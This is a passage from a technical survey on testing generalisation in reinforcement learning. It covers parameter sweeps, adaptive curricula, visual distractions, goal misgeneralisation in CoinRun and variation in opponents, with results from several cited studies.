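The HalfCheetah results show why the two kinds of test need separate scores. An ordinary test on new episodes from the training range would have suggested that the agent had almost mastered the task, but its extrapolation score was 38.5%. Videos of the robots partly explain what wider training changes. Agents trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but apparently better able to recover from a stumble.

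Packer and colleagues also tested two methods designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt, which trains mainly on the episodes where the agent does worst, raised PPO's average interpolation score from 71% to 85% and its extrapolation score from 48% to 59%. Combined with A2C, another standard algorithm, EPOpt barely learned, whereas A2C alone scored 77% and 64%. RL², which uses memory to adapt to the current parameters, scored 46% and 34% with A2C when it had two episodes to adapt, and 65% and 56% when it had one. The researchers concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. The results support this conclusion if "better" means more reliably across tasks and algorithms, but EPOpt did improve PPO's average scores.

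In MountainCar, extrapolation scores were higher than interpolation scores. The extreme version includes many light cars with strong engines, which reach the hilltop quickly. Going outside the training range made many levels easier, so researchers need to check separately whether changing a parameter actually makes the task harder.

The design also does not show which parameter caused a low score, because the extreme version moves every parameter outside its range at once. The environments would have allowed a test that moved one parameter at a time, but the researchers did not report one.

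### One parameter at a time, then two

*Contextualize Me* (2022), which introduced the CARL library of adjustable environments, trained an agent on the default version of Pendulum and then tested it with each parameter in turn set to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default value. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made almost no difference to the agent's performance. The agent did badly at several values of gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed and time-step length.

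The performance curves also had different shapes. The agent performed poorly with very short and very long pendulums, and its performance changed gradually in between. When maximum speed was varied, the agent performed poorly below about 0.7 times the default, then improved abruptly. A test at only two values could easily have missed that threshold.

A low score at some parameter value may mean that no agent could do well there. To estimate the best possible performance, the CARL team trained a separate CartPole agent on each of 64 pole lengths and compared them with one agent trained on all 64. The general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes. Most of the pole lengths were therefore solvable, and the general agent did worse because it had to handle them all with one policy that could not observe the pole length.

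The team then ran the full set of tests that Kirk and colleagues describe, varying the pole length and the time between updates in CartPole. Agents trained on all pairings of the two values within a range did fairly well there and in fairly large areas outside it. If the training set left out some pairings, however, agents did not reliably handle them, even when they could observe the parameter values.

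Agents that could not observe the parameter values did much better when pole length and gravity varied together than with the other pair. The team suspects that the effects of these two parameters cancel out. If so, a combination of values can be new while the pole still moves in a familiar way. Whether an agent appears able to handle new combinations therefore depends on which pair the researcher chose.

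### The hidden parameters of Procgen

Procgen's generators have always had internal parameters, but users could set only the seeds and an easy or hard mode. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote the code of all 16 games to expose more than 200 of these parameters, including map size, maximum episode length, agent speed, the reward for finishing and how much of the level is visible. The changes make each simulation step about 10% slower.

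In *Leaper*, one of the games, the player crosses a series of lanes, much as in *Frogger*. In the original suite, a researcher cannot choose the number of lanes, so a low score on new levels might come from more lanes, a different arrangement or unfamiliar artwork. With C-Procgen, the researcher could train an agent on levels with one to three lanes, then test it on levels with two, four and five, keeping the distributions of everything else the same. A drop in score between three and four lanes would suggest that the number of lanes was the cause, either because the agent fails to extend what it has learned or because the longer crossing is harder for any agent.

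Tan and colleagues show that the old modes were a poor substitute because some levels in the easy mode are harder than some in the hard mode. C-Procgen can also report the parameter values the generator chose for each episode. A researcher can therefore test on random levels as usual and then sort the results by number of lanes, without the labelling work that Kirk and colleagues thought seed-based generation required.

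C-Procgen lists the lack of a standard evaluation protocol among its limitations. Because it has so many parameters, two studies can both report results on *Leaper* while testing on quite different levels. The original Procgen scores are coarse, but most come from the same few settings, which makes them easier to compare.

### A difficulty parameter that adapts to the agent

Researchers can also combine several properties into a single difficulty parameter. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* uses a parameter from 0 to 1 in four games, *Zelda*, *Solarfox*, *Frogs* and *Boulderdash*. Raising it adds dangerous or collectable objects and makes the layout harder to navigate, and in *Frogs* and *Boulderdash* it also enlarges the playable area. The number of possible levels grows as well, from around 10⁸ at low difficulty to 10²⁴ at high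 difficulty. A drop in score between difficulty 0.5 and 1 could come from any of these changes.

The team compared training at a constant difficulty of 1 with training in which difficulty followed the agent. In the adaptive version, difficulty starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss. If the agent wins with probability p, the expected change after an episode is

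0.01p − 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01(2p − 1)

Difficulty tends to rise when the agent's chance of winning is above one half and fall when it is below. It therefore tends towards the level at which the agent wins half its episodes, unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. A weak agent at difficulty 0.2 and a strong one at 0.8 can have the same training win rate, so it is not a reliable way to compare them.

For this reason the team tested all agents on the same fixed levels: 30 generated at difficulty 0.5, 30 generated at difficulty 1, and the five that human designers had made for each game. The table gives average scores, with the highest possible score in the last column.

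| Game and test levels | Trained at difficulty 1 | Trained adaptively | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zelda*, difficulty 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| *Zelda*, difficulty 1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| *Zelda*, human-designed | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| *Frogs*, difficulty 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| *Frogs*, difficulty 1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| *Frogs*, human-designed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| *Solarfox*, difficulty 0.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 30.8 |
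| *Solarfox*, difficulty 1 | 32.4 | 21.4 | 51.8 |
| *Solarfox*, human-designed | 28.4 | 17.3 | 46.0 |
| *Boulderdash*, difficulty 0.5 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 |
| *Boulderdash*, difficulty 1 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 29.8 |
| *Boulderdash*, human-designed | 7.0 | 1.8 | 50.0 |

In *Frogs*, adaptive training succeeded, while agents that started on the hardest levels learned nothing. In *Boulderdash*, the adaptive agents stopped winning when difficulty reached about 0.2, so they never practised on anything harder. The test at 0.5 therefore required them to extrapolate, whereas the agents trained at 1 had practised on levels harder than those in the test. The adaptive agents never reached the hardest levels in *Solarfox* either, but the comparison with training at difficulty 1 is weak because the team had completed only one such run.

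Raw scores can mislead when difficulty changes. The harder levels of *Zelda* offer more points, so the adaptive agents scored higher at difficulty 1 than at 0.5 even though their share of the maximum score fell from 87% to 66%.

The human-designed levels tested something that the difficulty parameter did not cover. In *Solarfox*, agents trained at difficulty 1 earned about 62% of the maximum score on these levels, almost the same share as on generated levels. But in *Frogs*, agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won none of the human-designed ones.

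To find out why, the team compared the layouts of the human-designed levels with 1,000 generated levels per game. All five human-designed *Boulderdash* levels differed greatly from the generated ones. One human-designed *Frogs* level had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four resembled a group of generated levels, and the team could not fully explain why agents failed on them. A difficulty of 1 refers only to the hardest levels this generator can make, so an agent that can handle those may still fail on levels of a different design.

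### Automatic curricula

The rule of adding or subtracting 0.01 is a simple automatic curriculum, a procedure that chooses training levels based on the agent's performance. Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, compare it with the method OpenAI used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In the simulation, training began with a 5.7 cm cube, and the range of sizes widened to 5.47–6.13 cm as the hand improved. A 6 cm cube would therefore have tested extrapolation early in training and interpolation later.

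Many recent curricula belong to a family called unsupervised environment design, in which a "teacher" program proposes levels for a "student" agent. A common aim is to find levels where the student has high regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − the student's return

Regret is zero on a level that the student has mastered, and also on a level that no agent can solve, because the best possible return is then no higher than the student's. The teacher should thus avoid both trivial and impossible levels. In practice nobody knows the best possible return on most levels, so each method needs an estimate. PAIRED, the original method from 2020, works as follows:

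1. The teacher, itself a learning agent, builds a level.
2. Two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, play it.
3. The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's serves as the estimate of regret.
4. The protagonist learns to reduce this difference, while the teacher and the antagonist learn to increase it.

In theory, if training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist learns the policy that minimises its worst regret on any level. Training often does not reach one. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trained PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the teacher draws the track. Early on, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. The teacher could then keep its estimate of regret high with very simple tracks, and after 2 million steps the tracks became much less complex. After 5 million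 steps, the protagonist still could not drive round a plain circular track. The complexity of a curriculum's levels therefore does not measure what the agent has learned.

Later methods mostly changed how the teacher finds and scores levels. PLR generates levels at random and replays those with the highest estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small edits to the replayed levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returned to a teacher that builds levels, gave it more frequent feedback and introduced a new estimate of regret. This method outperformed existing ones, especially in larger environments.

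Other papers replace regret with a score based on success. *No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of earlier methods to poor estimates of regret, and scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. Learnability is highest when the student succeeds half the time, which is also the point the 0.01 rule moves towards. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats regret and success as the two main ways of choosing training scenarios.

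In all these methods, the student's performance determines its next training levels, which in turn affect its performance. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the two as coupled. Two agents trained with the same curriculum method can therefore end up with different training sets, in which case neither their training scores nor the gaps between their training and test scores are directly comparable.

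Under Kirk and colleagues' formal definition of the problem, a learning algorithm may change how often it draws each training context, as long as it never draws one from outside the training set. The test contexts do not depend on the agent. For a fair comparison, the researcher should fix them before training and use the same ones for every agent. It also helps to record the range of values on which each agent actually trained, since a test level may be interpolation for one agent and extrapolation for another.

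### A common test for fourteen curricula

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, used this approach with simulated four-legged robots. They trained the same learning algorithm under 14 curricula on each of five robots, with five runs each and the same number of training steps for all agents on a given robot. A level is a piece of terrain with eight adjustable parameters, including slope, stair height and gap width. A separate difficulty value, d, scales each parameter between flat ground and its full value, so at d = 0.25 a 4 cm stair becomes 1 cm high.

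Every agent then took the same tests. One used 2,048 random terrains at d = 0.25, and another used seven kinds of structured terrain, such as staircases and trenches, absent from every curriculum. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour, walked far enough without falling. In the terrain curriculum, which is common in robotics, difficulty rises when at least half the robots on a terrain succeed and falls when they do not get far.

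| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Random, always easy (d = 0.1) | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

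On random terrain, agents trained only on easy levels did as well as those trained with the terrain curriculum. On structured terrain, the terrain curriculum was ahead by 7 points on Go1 and by more than 14 on Barkour. A researcher who tested only on random terrain might therefore have concluded that adapting difficulty to the agent doesn't help. Replay by learnability did poorly on Barkour's random terrain but scored highest on its structured terrain, although its lead over the terrain curriculum was too small to be reliable.

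The comparison also shows why training difficulty should be allowed to differ from test difficulty. Gilewicz and colleagues ran another test at full difficulty, on terrain from the same distribution as in the first row of the table. Agents trained on that distribution from the start were not among the best on any robot. But on three of the robots, no method solved more than 5% of these terrains, so the test could barely distinguish good agents from bad ones. A fixed test therefore needs several difficulties.

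How researchers summarise results on a fixed test can also affect how methods compare. In a navigation task in *No Regrets*, all the methods had similar average success over the whole range of levels, but replay by learnability did better on the levels each method found hardest. A worst-case score like this will be too low if researchers use the same episodes to pick the hardest levels and to score them. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50% on every level and plays each one four times. Some levels will look hard by chance, and the agent's average on the lowest-scoring quarter will be only about 19%. Gilewicz and colleagues avoid this bias by using one set of episodes to pick the hardest levels and another to score them.

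Another test increased one terrain parameter at a time, with the terrain otherwise flat, and measured the largest value at which the robot still succeeded half the time. On the Go1 robot, agents trained with the terrain curriculum climbed stairs up to 4.1 cm high, compared with 3.9 cm for those trained with ACCEL (both heights are in units scaled to the robot's size). On the Go2 and Spot robots, no curriculum produced an agent that could cross any gap.

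## Varying the richness of the world

Besides making levels harder, for example with a taller stair or a weaker engine, a researcher can make the set of levels more varied while keeping them about as hard as before. The simplest way is to change something that the best policy can ignore, such as the colour of a maze's walls, which does not affect the shortest route to the goal. Other changes can affect difficulty, so the new levels must be matched to the old ones. If the goal moves to a new cell, for example, the path to it should stay about as long, since a longer path alone can lower the score.

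The number of levels should stay constant too. An experiment on wall colour could use 1,000 training mazes throughout, painted in one colour scheme, then in 10, then in 100. If the researcher also added mazes, a better test score might come from the new layouts.

### Four things that can vary

Kirk and colleagues sort variation by which part of the decision process the context changes. The last column of the table lists what a researcher would need to match to keep difficulty roughly constant.

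| What varies | What the context changes | Examples | What to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The distribution π₀ᶜ | Layout, objects, the agent's position | Path length, number of obstacles |
| Dynamics | The transition rule pᶜ | Gravity, friction | The best achievable return |
| Appearance | What the agent observes in each state | Colours, backgrounds, camera angle | How visible the important objects are |
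| Reward | The reward function rᶜ | Which object the agent should collect | Effort needed to reach each goal |

Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 42 vary the starting state, 29 vary appearance, 20 vary reward and 19 vary dynamics. They explain that rearranging objects or changing how a scene looks is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Most environments combine several kinds of variation. Ten vary only appearance, nine vary only the starting state, one varies only dynamics and none varies only reward.

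### One policy must be able to solve every variant

Suppose a goal lies behind the left door in half the levels and behind the right door in the other half. The agent can open only one door, and nothing it observes indicates which is correct. Each level is trivial on its own, but no policy can average more than 50%. An agent trained only on levels with the goal on the left would score 100% in training. Adding the other levels would halve its score, but that drop would not measure how well it generalises.

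*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes excluding such cases by requiring that a single policy be optimal on every training and test level. Image classification meets this condition almost automatically, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. New textures in CoinRun also meet it, because they do not affect which action is best.

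Hidden changes to dynamics often break the rule. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes only the current position and speed of each joint, which is not enough to work out the strength of gravity. A policy without memory must therefore act the same way under weak and strong gravity, although the best actions differ. It can still learn the compromise with the highest average return, which may be enough if the aim is a robust robot. But a low score at one value of gravity may reflect this compromise rather than a failure to generalise. The CARL team's general CartPole agent had the same limitation because it could not observe the pole length.

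The two main remedies are to add the value of gravity to the agent's observations or to give the agent a memory so that it can infer gravity from how the robot has moved so far. Irpan and Song cite a robot policy with memory whose internal state encoded the hidden physical parameters. When the reward varies, the agent usually also needs some indication of the current goal.

### Changing appearance alone

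The DeepMind Control Suite is a popular set of simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Its standard images have constant lighting and a plain background, so everything that changes in the image matters to the task. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three kinds of distraction to six of these tasks and left the physics unchanged. Each has a strength, β, from 0 to 1:

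- **Camera:** The camera can swing or roll by up to 90β degrees, and its distance ranges from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original.
- **Colour:** The red, green and blue values of every object can each shift by up to β.
- **Background:** Real videos play behind the robot. The researcher can vary the number of videos, up to 60, or blend them with the original background using weight β.

Distractions can stay fixed during an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame.

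In the first experiment, agents trained for 500,000 steps without distractions, and the two best methods averaged 836 and 820 out of a possible 1,000. The researchers then tested the trained agents with one kind of distraction at a time, which gave a performance curve for each. The best methods lost half their score at a camera strength of 0.2, where the view shifts by at most 18 degrees, and at a colour strength of 0.6. A faint background video, with a blending weight below 0.1, did as much damage as this large change of colour. The three scales have no common unit, so these numbers do not mean that camera changes are three times as harmful as colour changes.

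In the next experiment, agents also trained with the distractions. This helped with backgrounds and somewhat with camera changes, but hardly with colours. The researchers then combined all three kinds of distraction in an easy setting (camera and colour strength 0.1, with four videos) and a medium one (strength 0.2, with eight videos). The table gives the results for QT-Opt+RAD, a standard algorithm that trains on randomly cropped images, when the distractions changed during the episode. Each number is a share of the score without distractions.

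| Setting | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Product of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The combined distractions lowered the score much more than they would have if each had removed its own share independently, in which case the last two columns would match. This was true of every method and setting in the comparison, so testing one distraction at a time would have overestimated performance under the combination. In the medium setting, the best methods barely outperformed a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from the scene.

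Newer methods handle distractions much better. QT-Opt+RAD averaged 343 in the easy setting with changing distractions, the best result in the original study. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with 701 for its own method, VIBES, tested on background videos held out from training. Many agents learn an internal model of the world by reconstructing each image, which forces them to store the background as well. VIBES instead learns to predict the reward and its own next internal state. Adding image reconstruction to the same network lowered the average to 417, although the score on one of the six tasks rose.

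Freed and colleagues also looked at what the agents stored. They trained robot arms to lift a cube in front of indoor scenes drawn from a pool of 88. For each internal state of the agent, they found the five most similar states from other episodes. With DreamerV3, a well-known method based on reconstruction, 41% of these came from the same scene, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. Yet the two agents' returns did not differ significantly. An agent can store a lot of irrelevant detail without doing noticeably worse at the task, so a good score is not proof that the agent has learned to ignore the background.

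*VIGOR* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, training agents in scenes without distractions and then testing them with seven kinds of unseen visual change, at two or three levels of difficulty. Its method averaged 778 on the DeepMind tasks, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2, the algorithm it builds on. On a set of robot-arm tasks, it scored 132 and TD-MPC2 scored 40. Unseen camera rotations remained difficult. Unlike new colours or backgrounds, a rotation changes where everything appears in the image.

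### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that fails these visual tests usually becomes clumsy. An agent can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun.

The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. As usual in CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

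An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed this, because new seeds never move the coin. The generalisation gap is close to zero whether the agent has learned to go to the coin or to go right. The 100,000 levels varied in layout and artwork but not in the coin's position, the one property that would have distinguished the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, moving the coin in a larger share of the training levels for each one. They counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, in which it reaches the end of the level but misses the coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

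An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers estimated how often a policy would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it slightly less often than this baseline. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) gives figures for a similar experiment, in which a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Without the baseline, 59% would look like partial success. The difference between the two agents could come simply from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

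These figures also show that the training reward barely penalises the wrong goal. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits about half of the moved ones, moving the coin in 2% of levels means it loses the reward in only about 1% of all training levels. In CoinRun, moving the coin this rarely was enough to change what agents learned.

An agent that appears to have learned to "go right" might instead have learned to head for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. PPO also trains a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

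How much variety an agent needs depends on the environment. In a maze game, researchers trained agents with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then widened the region where it could appear. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. By contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun experiment in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in the level.

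Sometimes the training levels do not determine which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the test shows the agent's preference, but researchers have to specify the intended goal separately before they can call that preference wrong.

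### Rare levels and minimax regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how rare informative levels can be before ordinary training may miss them. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue a substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. A CoinRun level with a moved coin is usually distinguishing. Here, α is the share of such levels in training, and returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

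An agent that pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training could produce an agent that pursues the substitute goal, though the theorem does not show that it will.

The alternative is to minimise the agent's maximum regret across all levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within ε of this optimum then has a regret of at most ε on each level, including the distinguishing ones, however rare they were in the original training set. This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary that always finds the levels with the highest regret.

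The team tested both approaches in three grid worlds, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse must find cheese that nearly always lies in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse might chase the dish instead. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns rewards only for opening chests, but in most training levels keys are scarce and worth hoarding. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 1% distinguishing levels in Cheese on a Dish and about 10% in the other two, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

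Training methods that favour levels with high regret usually worked with smaller shares of distinguishing levels. All of those tested succeeded in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest method combined ACCEL with exact calculations of the best possible return. It was robust in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

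When ACCEL had to estimate that return from the agents' past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The estimate was unreliable because agents rarely open many chests by chance on the distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL's edits could create some.

In one test, the team varied only the cheese's position, moving it through 122 positions while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting cell fixed. They then coloured each cell of the maze by the agent's average return. The stronger methods succeeded over a larger part of the maze. An average over random mazes would show this improvement but not where the agent still fails.

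### When a richer world is harder to learn

Adding variety to the training levels can change how well the agent learns the task itself. When Stone and colleagues trained agents with more background videos, scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off, but scores on the training videos fell. The robot and its task stayed the same, but the agents had more to learn in the same 500,000 steps, so a low score on new videos could partly reflect unfinished learning. Kirk and colleagues note that increasing randomisation generally makes training harder and often requires many more steps.

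Park and colleagues found a similar effect when they distorted the training images. The table shows average returns on two DeepMind tasks with unseen distractions. Weak distortion shifts the image slightly, while strong distortion overlays another picture on it.

| Training images | Easy distractions | Hard distractions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weakly distorted | 774 | 607 | 167 |
| All strongly distorted | 424 | 375 | 49 |
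| Half weakly, half weakly and strongly (the full method) | 864 | 781 | 83 |

Agents trained only on strongly distorted images had the smallest drop but also the lowest scores, so they seem to have learned the task poorly rather than become robust to distractions. On the robot-arm tasks, however, strong distortion gave better results than weak distortion, so adding variety does not always hurt more than it helps.

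A reference agent can help to separate unfinished learning from poor generalisation. The researcher trains it directly on the test variants, with the same network and number of steps, and records its score there, R(ref). If the training and test variants are equally hard, another agent's shortfall on the test splits into two parts:

R(ref) − R(test) = [R(ref) − R(train)] + [R(train) − R(test)]

The first part measures how far the agent's performance on its training variants falls below the reference agent's performance on the test variants. The second part is the generalisation gap. In an example with invented numbers, the reference agent scores 800.

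| Training set | Training score | Test score | Learning shortfall | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 backgrounds | 700 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 60 backgrounds | 450 | 430 | 350 | 20 |

The test scores are almost equal, but the first agent probably needs more variety and the second needs more training or a larger network. If the test variants are very rich, the reference agent may not finish learning them either, and its score will then underestimate what is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents trained only on distinguishing levels as a reference. Some of their test levels had no solution, so these agents' scores showed roughly how high a return to expect.

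Researchers can also train each agent until it solves the same share of its own training levels, say 90%, and then test it. When training scores are equal, a smaller generalisation gap indicates better generalisation. The agent in the richer world will probably need more training steps to reach that score, so researchers should report the number of steps as well. Some agents may never reach 90%, so researchers can save copies of each agent during training and compare copies with similar training scores.

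A simpler check is to train for longer, since a poor test score caused by unfinished learning should improve with more steps. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for substantially longer in Cheese on a Dish, those given ordinary training became only slightly more robust. Their agents also earned high returns on the non-distinguishing levels and reached the substitute goal efficiently on the distinguishing ones. Unfinished learning therefore explains little of that failure.

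The confound is smaller when the variety appears only in the test, as in Stone and colleagues' first experiment. Those agents had already learned to control the robot from clean images, so any later drop in performance came from the distractions. But this design measures how well agents handle a kind of change they have never encountered, so it cannot show how much they would gain from training in a richer world.

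## Varying the competence of opponents

An agent's opponent can count as part of the context, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, write this out formally for two-player games. Let T(s, a, b) be the rule for the next state when the agent takes action a and the opponent takes action b in state s. If the opponent O has a fixed policy π_O, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the rule

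Tᴼ(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b ∼ π_O(· | s)

The last part means that O's policy supplies the action b. A new opponent changes how b is chosen, even if the map and the rules of the game stay the same. So an agent that trains against a single opponent has met only one value of this part of the context, however many maps it has played.

### Setting an opponent's strength

Many games come with a scripted opponent that has difficulty levels. Google Research Football, an 11-a-side football simulator, has a rule-based opponent whose difficulty can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. Higher values make it react and decide faster. In *Google Research Football*, Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) suggest 0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. They trained separate agents at each difficulty for 500 million steps, with an extra reward for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. Agents trained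 with the IMPALA algorithm won by an average of 12.8 goals on easy, 5.5 on medium and 3.2 on hard.

Each agent trained and played at the same difficulty, so these scores measure how hard each opponent is to learn to beat, not how well a frozen agent copes with a change of opponent. Difficulty also does not rise evenly with θ, since the winning margin fell by about 13 goals per unit of θ between easy and medium but by only 7 between medium and hard. The level names are less reliable than the θ values, because *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses 0.5 for medium and calls it the default.

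Random errors are another way to weaken an opponent. With probability ε, the opponent makes a random move instead of the one it has chosen, so ε = 0 gives its full strength and ε = 1 gives random play. This works with almost any program, but the weakened opponent doesn't play like a typical weak player. It may play ten excellent moves and then give away a piece.

In board games, researchers often adjust how far the opponent searches. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model on six games, including Connect Four and Nim. Opponents using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates continuations of a game and favours moves that tend to lead to wins, ran 5, 10, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 simulations. The model's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, was 56.59% against random play. Against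 tree search, it fell from 35.24% with 5 simulations to 5.40% with 1,000.

The number of simulations is easier to interpret than the value of θ, but the same number doesn't produce equally strong opponents in every game. A program can search tic-tac-toe almost completely, so extra simulations soon stop improving its play, whereas they may keep helping in a larger game.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues also trained copies of the model against each opponent and tested every copy against the same four other opponents. Training against itself helped the model most. When one side was much stronger, it kept winning in the same few ways, so the model encountered fewer different actions. Duplicating the data from the weakest tree-search opponent to match the amount from self-play made the results worse. Changing a training opponent's strength can therefore change the variety of the training games as well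 as their difficulty.

Learning agents also provide opponents of graded strength. Researchers save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, during training and use early ones as weak opponents and late ones as strong opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program whose developers have released its whole training history. Training began against an early checkpoint that did no search. Whenever the new program won often enough, the researchers switched to a later checkpoint or allowed KataGo more search.

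Early checkpoints can differ from late ones in more than strength. A strategy that worked against the latest KataGo network also worked against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. The researchers suggest that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses.

### Overfitting to one opponent

In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) wrote two opponents for their own version of *Pong*. One, the perfect tracker, always moved its paddle towards the ball's height. The other, the partial tracker, did this only while the ball was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. The partial tracker should have been easier to beat, since it could be out of position when the ball came back.

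The partial tracker was harder to learn against than the perfect tracker. After 10,000 rounds of training against the partial tracker, the agent still could not score more than 15 points in a game to 21. Agents trained against the perfect tracker often won after about 6,000 rounds, but they did no better than random moves when they then faced the partial tracker or a human.

Neuwirth and Riley suspect that the agent used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was, the same shortcut that Blüml and colleagues found in the Atari version. The ball was 2 pixels wide, so the paddle was easier to see. With a 6-pixel ball, an agent learned to play well enough to compete with a human, which fits this explanation. Such a shortcut can make a performance curve misleading. If the researchers had plotted the first agent's score against the share of random moves its opponent made, the score would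 probably have fallen as the opponent got weaker.

In a 2023 robot air hockey competition, two simulated robot arms played 15-minute matches, and the organisers supplied a baseline opponent. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one agent only against this baseline and another, with the same settings, by self-play against copies of itself.

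| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent v. baseline | 14.5 : 0.1 |
| Self-play agent v. baseline | 6.1 : 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent v. self-play agent | 0.7 : 14.3 |

The baseline-trained agent would have looked like a much better player if the agents had been tested only against the baseline. Each agent learned partly from game sequences generated by its own world model, and Orsula had thought that this variety might be enough to prepare an agent for new opponents. The 0.7 to 14.3 defeat showed that it was not. The experiment compares only one agent of each kind, but the margin is very large.

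In each episode, the self-play agent faced an opponent picked at random from a pool of its own frozen checkpoints. The pool grew by one checkpoint every 1,000 episodes, up to a limit of 25. Orsula also varied the reward to create three styles of play. An aggressive agent gained as much from scoring a goal as it lost from conceding one, a balanced agent gained two-thirds as much, and a defensive agent gained nothing from scoring. A new agent then trained from the start against eight checkpoints of each style, plus the baseline.

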